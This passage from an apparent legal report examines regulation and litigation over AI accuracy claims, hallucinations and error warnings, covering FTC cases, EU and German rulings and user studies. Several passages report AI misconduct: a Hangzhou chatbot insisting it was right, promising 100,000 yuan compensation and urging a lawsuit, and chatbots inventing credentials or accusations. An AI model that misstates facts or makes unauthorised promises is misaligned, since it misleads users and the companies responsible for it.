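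The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone. It judges the overall impression an advertisement gives, so a literally true claim can still be deceptive. "99% accurate" may be true of the individual claims in a product's answers, but many customers would take it to mean that 99 answers in 100 are right. The figure would almost certainly count as material, because the FTC presumes that express claims are material.

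### Evidence before the claim

Under the substantiation rule, an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before publishing it. Suppose a deployer advertises a 2% error rate in March without testing, then runs a proper test in June and measures 1.5%. The deployer broke the rule for those three months even though the claim was true.

The FTC decides how much evidence is reasonable by weighing factors such as the type of product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would require. A claim about summaries of hospital records therefore needs stronger evidence than one about recipe suggestions. If a company advertises a certain level of proof, as in "independent tests show", it must have at least that much.

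No rule sets a sample size or a confidence level for AI products. But if a company had reviewed only 5,000 outputs, an expert would probably reject its claim of fewer than 1 error in 100,000, since supporting that claim requires reviewing at least 300,000. An expert might also reject a test of last spring's model as evidence about this autumn's model.

The FTC is also stricter about "up to" claims than contract law is. In 2012 it settled with five replacement window companies that had promised customers savings of "up to" some percentage on energy bills. The settlements allowed such claims only if all or almost all customers were likely to get the maximum. By that standard, a deployer that advertises "up to 99% accuracy" needs evidence that all or almost all customers are likely to get 99%.

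### Facts and puffery

The law doesn't require companies to have evidence for puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on. Whether a claim counts as puffery depends on whether someone could test it and how buyers would understand it in context.

| Phrase in an advertisement | Probable treatment | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Your brilliant new colleague" | puffery | none |
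| "Highly accurate" | could be either; a factual claim if a figure stands beside it | a test that supports the figure |
| "More accurate than any other lease assistant" | factual claim | tests of rival products on the same questions |
| "99% accurate" | factual claim | a test that matches the product, its uses and the unit customers will assume |
| "Hallucination-free" | factual claim | a check that blocks every such error |

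Comparisons often count as factual claims even without a number. In 2024 the FTC brought a case against IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, partly because the company lacked evidence for its claim that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market.

### Pieces Technologies

The clearest case about a stated hallucination rate came from Texas. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarized hospital patients' conditions and treatment. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same number. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* also quotes the company's marketing as saying that the product drafts notes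 for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to".

In a press release marking its first million summaries, Pieces Technologies mentioned a "hallucination guarantee" and said it was on track for fewer than one severe hallucination per million summaries. To support that figure under the rule of three, the company would have to review 3 million summaries, three times as many as its product had written, and find no severe hallucinations.

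On 18 September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces, a company that had been receiving patients' data in real time from at least four major Texas hospitals. In the press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024), his office accused Pieces of deceptive claims that put the public interest at risk. It was more cautious about the company's accuracy figures, calling them "likely inaccurate" and saying they "may have deceived" hospitals. Paxton's office didn't announce an error rate of its own, so the case doesn't establish how often the product was wrong.

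WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* sets out what Pieces agreed to do:

- When it advertises a metric for its generative AI, it must explain what the metric means and how it calculated the result. Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim.
- It must not misrepresent its products' accuracy, or how it tests and monitors them.
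- It must tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations, including the risk of injury to patients from inaccurate output, and about misuses that make errors more likely.

Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) says the settlement lasts five years. Pieces paid nothing, although Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes that state law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

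Pieces denied breaking the law and stood by its hallucination rate. According to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company complained that the press release misrepresented the agreement, which it said doesn't mention product safety and deals only with how it reports hallucination rates. The company also said it had spent several years building a system to classify hallucinations in hospital summaries by severity because no industry-wide system existed.

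That last argument is partly fair, since somebody has to be the first to define severity. But without an industry standard, a hospital can't know what "severe" covers unless the company tells it. The company might count a summary that gives the wrong dose as severe but not one that gives the wrong ward, and that choice affects the rate. The settlement's first duty addresses this problem.

The advertised rate is harder to defend or challenge without knowing how many summaries people checked. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement. If that rate was right, fewer than 54 of them contained a severe hallucination. An honest account of its method would have to include the number of summaries reviewed and the number of errors found, so that a hospital could calculate an upper bound on the error rate.

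### Workado

The FTC's most relevant case concerns a product that detects AI-written text rather than generating it. Workado advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, announced in April 2025, independent testing found that it was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose text. Guessing by coin toss would be right about 50% of the time.

The difference probably came from the training data. Workado told customers that it had developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the model was trained or fine-tuned mainly on academic writing. The detector may have judged essays much more accurately than marketing copy. This distribution shift, described earlier, had legal consequences because Workado offered one accuracy figure to customers with all kinds of text.

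The FTC made its order against Workado final in August 2025. The company may not make claims about the effectiveness of its detection products unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance. The order didn't include a fine, but each later violation could cost the company more than $50,000.

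A detector is easier to test than a chatbot because the tester knows who or what wrote each text. With a generative product, the deployer and the regulator would have to agree on what counts as an error before either could show that a claim of 98% accuracy was false. This is less of a problem for the regulator under the substantiation rule, because it can ask for the company's evidence instead of measuring the error rate itself.

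### DoNotPay and Air AI

DoNotPay sold a subscription to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", which drafted legal documents. The FTC alleged in September 2024 that the company had never tested whether the output was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to notify past subscribers. It may no longer advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence that it does. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) dates the final order to January 2025.

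DoNotPay made a claim about quality when it compared its product with a lawyer, even though it never stated an error rate. Testing that claim would mean giving lawyers and the product the same work and comparing the results. Many deployers make similar claims when they advertise an "AI accountant" or "AI doctor".

In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which sold conversational AI to small businesses and entrepreneurs. The complaint mostly concerned promises about earnings and refunds, but it also covered claims that the product could replace human customer-service staff. The case shows that the FTC treats small businesses as consumers too.

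### The FTC's 2026 proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed applying the deception test to the goals that companies design their AI systems to pursue. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the proposal rests on the premise that AI companies have for years marketed their products, openly or by implication, as designed to give the best answer possible within technical and resource limits. A company that secretly steers answers towards another goal would therefore be deceiving its customers. The proposal's example is a developer that trains a model to override correct answers to make up for what the developer considers "historical injustices".

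PPC Land reports that the marketing cited includes Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". These phrases are probably puffery if read as promises about error rates, since "truth-seeking" doesn't tell anyone how often Grok is wrong. The FTC instead treats them as promises about what the company is trying to do, which a company could keep or break regardless of how accurate its product is.

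For this reason the proposal exempts ordinary hallucinations. In a comment opposing it, the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and 20 colleagues quote its position that hallucinations don't "in and of themselves" break the law, because they come from "technological and resource limitations" rather than from a decision to put other goals first. The exemption covers the errors but not false claims about how rare they are. If a deployer advertises a 2% error rate and the real one is 20%, the ordinary deception test still applies.

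It is also hard to tell whether an error comes from a technical limitation or a company's decision. The attorneys general warn that hallucinations may eventually become avoidable, and that any that remain would then result from developers' design choices. Hallucinations already result partly from companies' choices, because developers decide whether to reward guessing and deployers decide whether to pay for web search.

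The proposal focuses on ideology, but its reasoning also applies to a bank that advertises impartial advice while instructing its chatbot to recommend the bank's own loans. Such a bank would be pursuing an undisclosed goal at the expense of the best answer.

Under the proposal, a company could still pursue other goals if it told users prominently, but a disclaimer buried in the terms of service wouldn't be enough. Frankfurt Kurnit adds that a smaller, later disclosure doesn't cure a prominent false claim. That principle is much older than the proposal. Under it, a line below the chat box reading "AI can make mistakes" is unlikely to cure a false headline claim of "99% accurate".

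The proposal has an openly political purpose. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the FTC to explain how federal law applies to state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs". When the FTC (2026) asked for comments, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, invited people to describe "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". In the proposal, the FTC singles out Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems, argues that it could push companies to distort accurate answers, and claims that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026) points out that all but one of the proposal's examples are hypothetical. The exception is an ordinary deception case about a tool meant to replace human staff.

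CyberScoop reports in *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias* that the FTC received more than 300 comments, most of them critical. It also reports that the proposal's footnotes mention Anthropic more than half a dozen times, but that the proposal doesn't discuss Elon Musk's public interventions in Grok's answers.

Some critics object that the FTC lacks the power to do this. The attorneys general argue that only Congress or the courts can decide that federal law overrides state law, and the International Center for Law & Economics knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to obey both state and federal law. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argues that the policy would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough.

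Others dispute the premise that AI output could be neutral, or that consumers expect it to be accurate. The attorneys general point out that developers shape a model's output at every stage, from choosing the training data onwards. Three writers at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, call accuracy and performance "largely subjective". That objection is reasonable for the political questions the FTC has in mind, but not for most errors in this report, which concern matters of fact such as whether a lease requires six months' notice.

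NCLC (2026), a consumer law organisation, cites a count of 1,797 legal decisions involving hallucinated content as evidence that consumers don't widely trust AI. The FTC's proposal cites a figure of over 90% for the share of users who don't check AI answers further. Both could be right, since people can distrust chatbots in general and still not check a particular answer.

America First Legal, a conservative group, urged the FTC to adopt the proposal in full. Sayyed (2026) supports the parts that restate settled law, including the principle that AI products are not exempt from Section 5, and cites Workado and DoNotPay as examples of that principle.

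At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as proposed. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC intends to apply existing law. The rules on deception and substantiation matter much more for a deployer that wants to advertise an error rate.

### When the offence is saying too little

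Under European Union law, a company can mislead consumers by leaving out or hiding information that an average consumer needs to make an informed decision. Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, has applied this rule to warnings about hallucinations.

In June 2025 Italy's consumer protection authority, the AGCM, opened a case against DeepSeek, alleging that the company hadn't warned users clearly and immediately enough that its chatbot might give them inaccurate, misleading or invented information. The alleged offence was the inadequate warning; the authority didn't accuse DeepSeek of advertising a false error rate. It brought similar cases against Mistral, a French developer, and NOVA AI, an app that gives users access to several developers' models. The NOVA AI case suggests that a deployer can't leave the warning to the company that trained the model.

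In April 2026 the authority announced that it had accepted commitments in all three cases. The companies agreed to give users clearer and more prominent warnings that answers may be wrong. DeepSeek's commitments included warnings in Italian and further work to reduce hallucinations. By accepting commitments, the authority closed the cases without deciding whether the companies had broken the law and without fining them. A company that breaks its commitments can face a fine of up to €10 million.

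These cases give deployers a reason to admit errors but not to measure them, because a general warning doesn't have to include an error rate. The remedy also assumes that people who see a warning will take more care, which experiments can test.

In the US, a company that never states an error rate has no figure to substantiate, but in Italy, saying nothing about errors may itself be an offence. For a company that wants to say as little as possible, the safest minimum in both countries is therefore a clear warning about errors, with no number.

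### The EU AI Act's duty to state accuracy

The AI Act goes further for products it classes as high-risk, which include systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 15, these systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and their instructions for use must state that level and the metrics behind it. The duty falls on the seller, which the Act calls the "provider". The instructions go to the business that uses the system, such as an employer, but not necessarily to the job applicants it affects.

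Article 13 also requires the instructions to state the accuracy the provider found in testing, the accuracy users can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also describe how the system performs for particular groups of people. The provider of a tool that summarises and ranks job applications might therefore have to disclose that it makes more mistakes with CVs translated from other languages, which an average over all CVs would not show.

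The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy or prescribe a metric. A provider could declare only its error rate per claim, and an employer that wants the rate per summary would have to ask for it. Providers that break these rules can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties do not apply yet. Those for uses such as hiring and credit were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Even after these dates, a general chatbot or an assistant for reading leases would usually fall outside the high-risk category, so its deployer would have no duty under Article 15 to publish an accuracy figure.

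## When do courts hold a company to what its AI said?

A company that never states an error rate can still be sued over a single wrong answer. Courts have held companies responsible when their chatbots misinformed customers about the companies' own business. They have been more willing to excuse companies that offer general-purpose chatbots and warn users about errors. When an AI product says something false about a third party, the outcome has depended on the country and on whether the claimant wants money or an order to stop the false statements. There are few rulings so far, several come from lower courts, and some may change on appeal.

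### Customers misled by a company's own chatbot

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applying after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduction within a week, but Air Canada refused.

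The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the company made it carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that relying on it caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It also rejected the airline's defence that the chatbot had linked to the correct page, because customers had no reason to think that one part of the site was more reliable than another. Moffatt was awarded C$812.02, made up of C$650.88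 for the difference between the fares paid and the reduced fares with taxes, plus interest and fees.

The case is weaker authority on disclaimers than its fame suggests. Air Canada said that its contract terms protected it but never gave the tribunal a copy, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether such a term would work. Air Canada also didn't explain what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used generative AI. The law required only reasonable care. A company with good records of testing could argue that it had met that standard, but the tribunal mentioned no such evidence from Air Canada in its reasons.

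In a German case from May 2026, that argument was harder for the company to make. Aesthetify offers cosmetic treatments, and its two managing directors are doctors who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes them as social media personalities. When somebody asked the chatbot on Aesthetify's website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, it said yes and offered an appointment. Neither had completed any specialist training. In other answers, the chatbot gave them two specialist titles that don't exist.

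The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued under Germany's law against unfair competition and has published the judgment. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, which usually hears appeals but was the first court to hear this case, rejected each of Aesthetify's defences:

- Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers weren't the company's conduct. The court held that the chatbot was a technical tool that the company had chosen to use and could control. As proof of control, it pointed out that Aesthetify had easily stopped the false answers after the complaint, with a new instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist".
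- Aesthetify argued that it couldn't have foreseen the error, because an outside firm had built the chatbot using only accurate text from the company's website. The court held that foreseeability wasn't required, but that the error was foreseeable anyway. People considering cosmetic surgery will obviously ask about a doctor's qualifications, and a careful company would have known that a chatbot might invent an answer.
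- Aesthetify argued that users know AI makes mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles. The court replied that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted it.

The court cited no study for its claim about trust, which experiments can test. Its point about foreseeable questions is stronger. If the chatbot gave a false title in one answer out of ten, somebody who asked about the doctors' qualifications 30 times before the launch would have had a 96% chance of seeing the error at least once. A low average error rate over all questions wouldn't have helped Aesthetify, because the case was about three answers to questions that the company should have expected.

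The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the false claims and to pay the association €260 in costs. Each culpable violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000. The court did not decide whether a company is also responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question. It allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil cases. In June, CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the ruling as not final.

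### People about whom an AI said something false

A person whom an AI product falsely accuses may never have used it, and so may never have agreed to its terms. But how someone who read the accusation reacted to the product's warnings can still decide the case.

*Walters v. OpenAI* arose after Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covered gun issues, asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarise a lawsuit that a gun-rights group had brought against an official in Washington State. ChatGPT accurately summarised the passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link instead, it replied that it couldn't open links, but later produced a summary anyway. According to this summary, the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl soon established that the accusation was false and never published it.

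Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. In May 2025 a trial court there ruled for OpenAI without a full trial, on three separate grounds:

- No reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it couldn't open the link, OpenAI's general warnings said that it could make mistakes, and Riehl had other material about the lawsuit that contradicted the summary.
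- Walters hadn't shown fault. As a public figure, he had to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The court found that he hadn't even shown carelessness, since OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and had warned users about them.
- Walters had suffered no loss, and the law didn't entitle him to damages without one.

The warnings therefore helped OpenAI in two ways, by giving the reader reason to doubt the output and by serving as evidence of care. But each of the three grounds was enough to defeat the claim on its own, so the case doesn't establish that a warning alone protects a developer. Riehl was also unusually well informed. A landlord who got a similar accusation from ChatGPT about a prospective tenant might believe it and turn the tenant away.

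A Minnesota lawsuit against Google may test what happens when readers do believe the output. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, sued in 2025 over an AI Overview that allegedly contained a false report that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result. If it can prove this, it will have the evidence of loss that Walters lacked.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

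Two linked publishing companies won a similar dispute with Google in Germany. In January 2026 Google's search box suggested adding the word "scam" to the name of their online shop. The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes", described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, listed the features of the supposed scam and advised people not to pay. It had apparently confused the publisher with other companies. One of its linked sources, a law firm's article, didn't mention either publisher.

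LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled on 28 May 2026 that Google was directly liable. The court gave three arguments.

The court mainly argued that the overview was Google's own statement. A list of links shows what other people have written, but the overview answered the question in its own words and structure. It also included claims that none of the linked pages made, such as that the publisher was connected with the other companies. Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms, so it was responsible for the result.

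The court then explained why the special protection for search engines didn't apply. Under German case law, a search engine is liable for the pages it finds only after somebody has told it about an obvious violation. Courts created this rule because a search engine can't check the whole web, and people couldn't use the web without search engines. Neither reason applies to an AI Overview, because Google can compare the overview with the handful of pages it is based on, and people can find those pages without the overview.

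Google reasonably argued, as a fallback, that it shouldn't be liable until it had received a complaint. The court was willing to consider this, but the publishers had complained and Google still hadn't checked the overview against its sources. The court refused to limit Google's duty to obvious violations because that would leave victims without a remedy, since they couldn't sue the people who wrote the linked pages for false claims those people had never made.

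The third argument, made by Google's lawyers, is that users can follow the links and know that they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. A publisher can be liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The overview was also complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everybody had to check every link. The Hamm court made a similar point about Aesthetify's chatbot. A company that promotes an AI product as a quick way to get answers will find it hard to argue that nobody should rely on those answers.

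A visible warning by itself probably wouldn't have protected Google, because the court also held that people usually aren't excused for a statement just because further research could disprove it. But the overview's text contained no warning, so the court didn't have to decide what difference a prominent one would have made.

Google also had to prove that the overview's factual claims were true, because German law puts that burden on whoever spreads factual claims that seriously damage a business's reputation. Google pointed to critical customer reviews, but the court held that anonymous reviews didn't prove what they alleged. The court also gave opinions in the overview less protection as free speech because they came from an algorithm rather than from anyone's convictions.

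The publishers got an interim order, not damages. Google may not repeat the listed claims in such overviews, and each violation could cost it up to €250,000. By the time of the ruling, Google was showing a different overview, which warned readers not to confuse the publisher with one of the other companies. The court still issued the order because Google hadn't given a binding promise to stop and couldn't rule out that its algorithms would produce the same claims again. The order in effect requires an error rate of zero for a short list of statements. Google can't reliably achieve that by making AI Overviews more accurate on average, so it would need to filter out those statements or stop showing overviews for searches about the publisher.

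Google said in June that it would appeal the ruling, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable When* (2026). In Germany, cases about interim orders can't reach the Federal Court of Justice, so the Hamm case is more likely than Google's to produce a ruling that binds lower courts in practice.

### The Berlin ruling on the same product

Four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026) ruled for Google in another case about AI Overviews. A company that sells branded perfumes claimed that Google was infringing its trademarks when Google's AI answered requests for "scent twins", cheaper imitations of well-known perfumes. The answers named the brands and listed imitations, with links to the sellers.

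Under EU law, a company infringes a trademark in this way only if it uses the mark itself, in its own commercial communication, and has control over that use. The Berlin court held that Google met neither condition. It reasoned that a reasonably attentive user would understand the overview as a new format for search results, whether or not Google distanced itself from the content. The court also found that Google had no decisive influence on the content of the answers, which depended on what other people had published. A separate claim for unfair competition failed because a perfume seller and a search engine don't compete.

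The two courts disagree about whether an overview is Google's own content. Some of the disagreement comes from the legal question, since Google could make its own statement about a perfume without using the brand to sell anything. The facts also differed. According to SKW Schwarz, a law firm that compared the rulings, the Berlin court stressed that the AI's text reflected the actual search results. In Munich, the AI had added a connection that no linked page contained. The Berlin reasoning is hard to apply to an invented claim, because nobody else had published anything that could have determined what the AI said.

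Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on liability, and cites rulings from Frankfurt and Hamburg in 2025 as well as the Munich and Hamm rulings. That seems right for false statements, but the Berlin decision suggests that the convergence doesn't extend to everything an AI product shows.

### A user who relied on a general chatbot

In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled on a case in which a chatbot had promised to pay for an error. In June 2025, a user surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When Liang objected, the chatbot said it was right, promised 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) in compensation if it was wrong, and suggested suing in that court. It said it was wrong only after Liang showed it the university's official information. Liang sued the company behind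 the chatbot for 9,999 yuan.

The court dismissed the claim. An AI system isn't a legal person and can't make a binding promise, and the company had never authorised the chatbot to make promises on its behalf. The court also declined to treat the service like a defective product, for which a company can be liable without fault. Liang therefore had to prove carelessness, harm and a causal link between them. The court held that a provider of a general chatbot must warn users clearly and use the industry's usual accuracy measures, but doesn't have to guarantee that every answer is correct. The company had displayed warnings and used document search to reduce errors, and Liang couldn't prove a loss. Neither side appealed.

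This can be reconciled with Moffatt's victory over Air Canada, whose chatbot had also promised money. The Canadian tribunal compensated Moffatt for a loss caused by careless information about the airline's own fares. It didn't enforce the chatbot's statement as a contract. Air Canada had also put its chatbot on its website to answer questions about fares, while few people would expect a general chatbot to have authority to pay them 100,000 yuan. A deployer that connects a chatbot to its refund system would be in a much weaker position than the company in Hangzhou, because it would have given the chatbot a role in deciding who gets paid.

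### Why the results differ

| Case | Who was harmed or misled | Law | Winner | Weight of warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | a customer | negligent misrepresentation | customer | none; the airline never produced its terms |
| Aesthetify (Hamm) | potential patients | unfair competition | consumer association | none; the court rejected the argument that users know AI errs |
| Walters | a person the output accused | defamation | OpenAI | high; they made the output less believable and showed care |
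| Google (Munich) | companies the output accused | protection of business reputation | publishers | the overview contained none, and links to sources didn't help |
| Google (Berlin) | a perfume seller | trademarks and unfair competition | Google | users understood the format without one |
| Hangzhou | a user | negligence | chatbot company | high; they showed care |

Much of the difference in outcomes comes from what the claimants asked for. Walters and Liang sought damages, so they had to prove fault and loss, and neither claimant could. The claimants in Munich and Hamm sought injunctions, which don't require proof of fault or loss under German law. Moffatt also sought money, but could show both a careless statement and a loss of C$650.88. If the Munich publishers had sued for damages in Georgia, they would have had to show what Google did carelessly and what business they lost.

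The courts also differed in which reader they considered. The Georgia court looked at one journalist, Riehl, who had received several warnings and didn't believe the output, while the German courts looked at what an average user would understand. A company can't know in advance who will read a false answer, so it would be unwise to rely on a reader like Riehl.

The subject of the answer also matters. An airline knows its own refund rules, and a clinic knows its doctors' qualifications. Each can give its chatbot the right answers and test whether it repeats them. The developer of a general chatbot can't do this for every university campus, and the Hangzhou court didn't expect it to.

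A measured error rate would help a company in only some of these cases. Where the claimant must prove carelessness, records of testing and a low error rate are evidence of care. They don't help against a German order to stop making a false statement, because the order concerns that one statement and not the average error rate. Testing records can also count against the company. If a deployer's audit finds that 5% of answers about refunds are wrong and the deployer changes nothing, it can't later argue that the error in a customer's case was unforeseeable.

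### Laws that remove some defences

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Aesthetify made essentially this argument in Hamm. The claimant still has to establish a legal claim, and the defendant can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly to blame. A warning that the user ignored could therefore reduce what a company has to pay.

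The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further for certain kinds of harm. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove the manufacturer was careless. A deployer that sells an AI product under its own name can count as the manufacturer, even if it rents the model from a developer. The developer may also be liable if the model was defective.

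The directive covers only some losses, and only individuals can claim for them:

| Loss | Covered? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | yes | a medical assistant recommends a dangerous dose and the patient takes it |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | yes | a companion chatbot's answers cause a diagnosed illness |
| Damage to property not used only for work | yes | a home-repair assistant's instructions cause a fire |
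| Loss or corruption of data not used for work | yes | an agent deletes a family's photographs |
| Purely financial loss | no | a lease assistant gives the wrong notice date and the tenant owes another year's rent |
| Damage to reputation | no | an AI search answer wrongly calls a business a scam |

Most of the errors described in this report cause financial loss, so they fall outside the directive. Moffatt couldn't have used it to recover the airfare, and the Munich publishers couldn't have used it against Google. National laws on contracts, negligence and reputation still apply to these cases.

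Even for injuries, the claimant has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. One wrong answer may not prove this. However, courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes it too difficult to prove. A company that has measured its product's error rate may therefore have to hand over the results. How courts will treat harmful advice is also uncertain. The directive's introductory text says that information is not a product, so a manufacturer might argue that a false answer is only information, like a mistake in a book. The claimant could reply that the defect lies in the software that generated the answer.

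Where the directive applies, a company can't exclude or limit its liability by contract, so an "as is" clause or a cap of $100 has no effect on an injured person's claim. Warnings still matter, because courts consider a product's instructions and presentation when deciding how safe people can expect it to be. But according to the directive's introductory text, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The maker of a medical assistant that often recommends dangerous doses couldn't avoid liability by telling patients to double-check.

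## Do warnings about errors change how much people rely on AI answers?

Many chatbots display a general warning such as "AI can make mistakes". The clearer warnings that Italy's competition authority secured rest on the assumption that users who see a warning will take more care. In experiments, general warnings have had little measurable effect on whether people follow AI answers. Expressing doubt about a particular answer has a larger effect, probably because it prompts some people to check.

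### Trusting less and trusting better

Suppose a product gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. Without a warning, users accept 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. The table shows how two hypothetical warnings might change those rates.

| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 72 | 8 | 18 | 2 |
| Warning that lowers trust everywhere | 56 | 24 | 14 | 6 |
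| Warning that helps people spot errors | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 |

Both warnings reduce the number of wrong answers that people accept, so both would look successful in a study that counted only those. But the first warning also makes people reject 16 more right answers, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong stays at 20% (14 out of 70). The second warning lowers that share to 10% (8 out of 80).

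Researchers call the second result an improvement in appropriate reliance, which means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. A survey of how much people trust a product can't distinguish over-reliance from under-reliance.

### The general notice

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested ChatGPT's own notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students diagnosed three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. They then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for whichever diagnosis they hadn't chosen. Students who saw a prominent warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

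The title slightly overstates the result. The 95% confidence interval includes the possibility that the warning halved the odds of students changing their diagnosis, and the possibility that it more than doubled them. The students already gave ChatGPT's advice unusually little weight, so there was little reliance for a warning to reduce. Because the cases were ambiguous, changing a diagnosis wasn't clearly right or wrong, so the trial measured how much students relied on the advice but not whether they were right to.

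*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measured appropriate reliance. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They first answered each question without help, then saw advice from GPT-4o that the researchers had made good or bad, and answered again. One group's advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". Another group saw the words the model was least sure of highlighted in red or pink, and a third got the reasoning without the final answer. The table covers the logic questions on which the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

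| Message | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% |

The reminder worked like the second warning in the invented example, while highlighting seems to have lowered trust everywhere. The reminder's effect is the best result for a general notice, but it is fragile because it comes from two questions, was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and was one of several comparisons. The reminder didn't clearly improve appropriate reliance on the bean-counting task, and it didn't significantly raise people's final scores on either task. The researchers had also asked participants not to consult outside sources, so participants could only verify an answer by thinking again.

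*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies and concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures tested. In one of the studies, an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of the false statements they read. Describing where a system tends to fail looked more promising, because it helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. For the lease assistant, that would mean replacing "AI can make mistakes" with something like "This assistant often misreads handwritten amendments".

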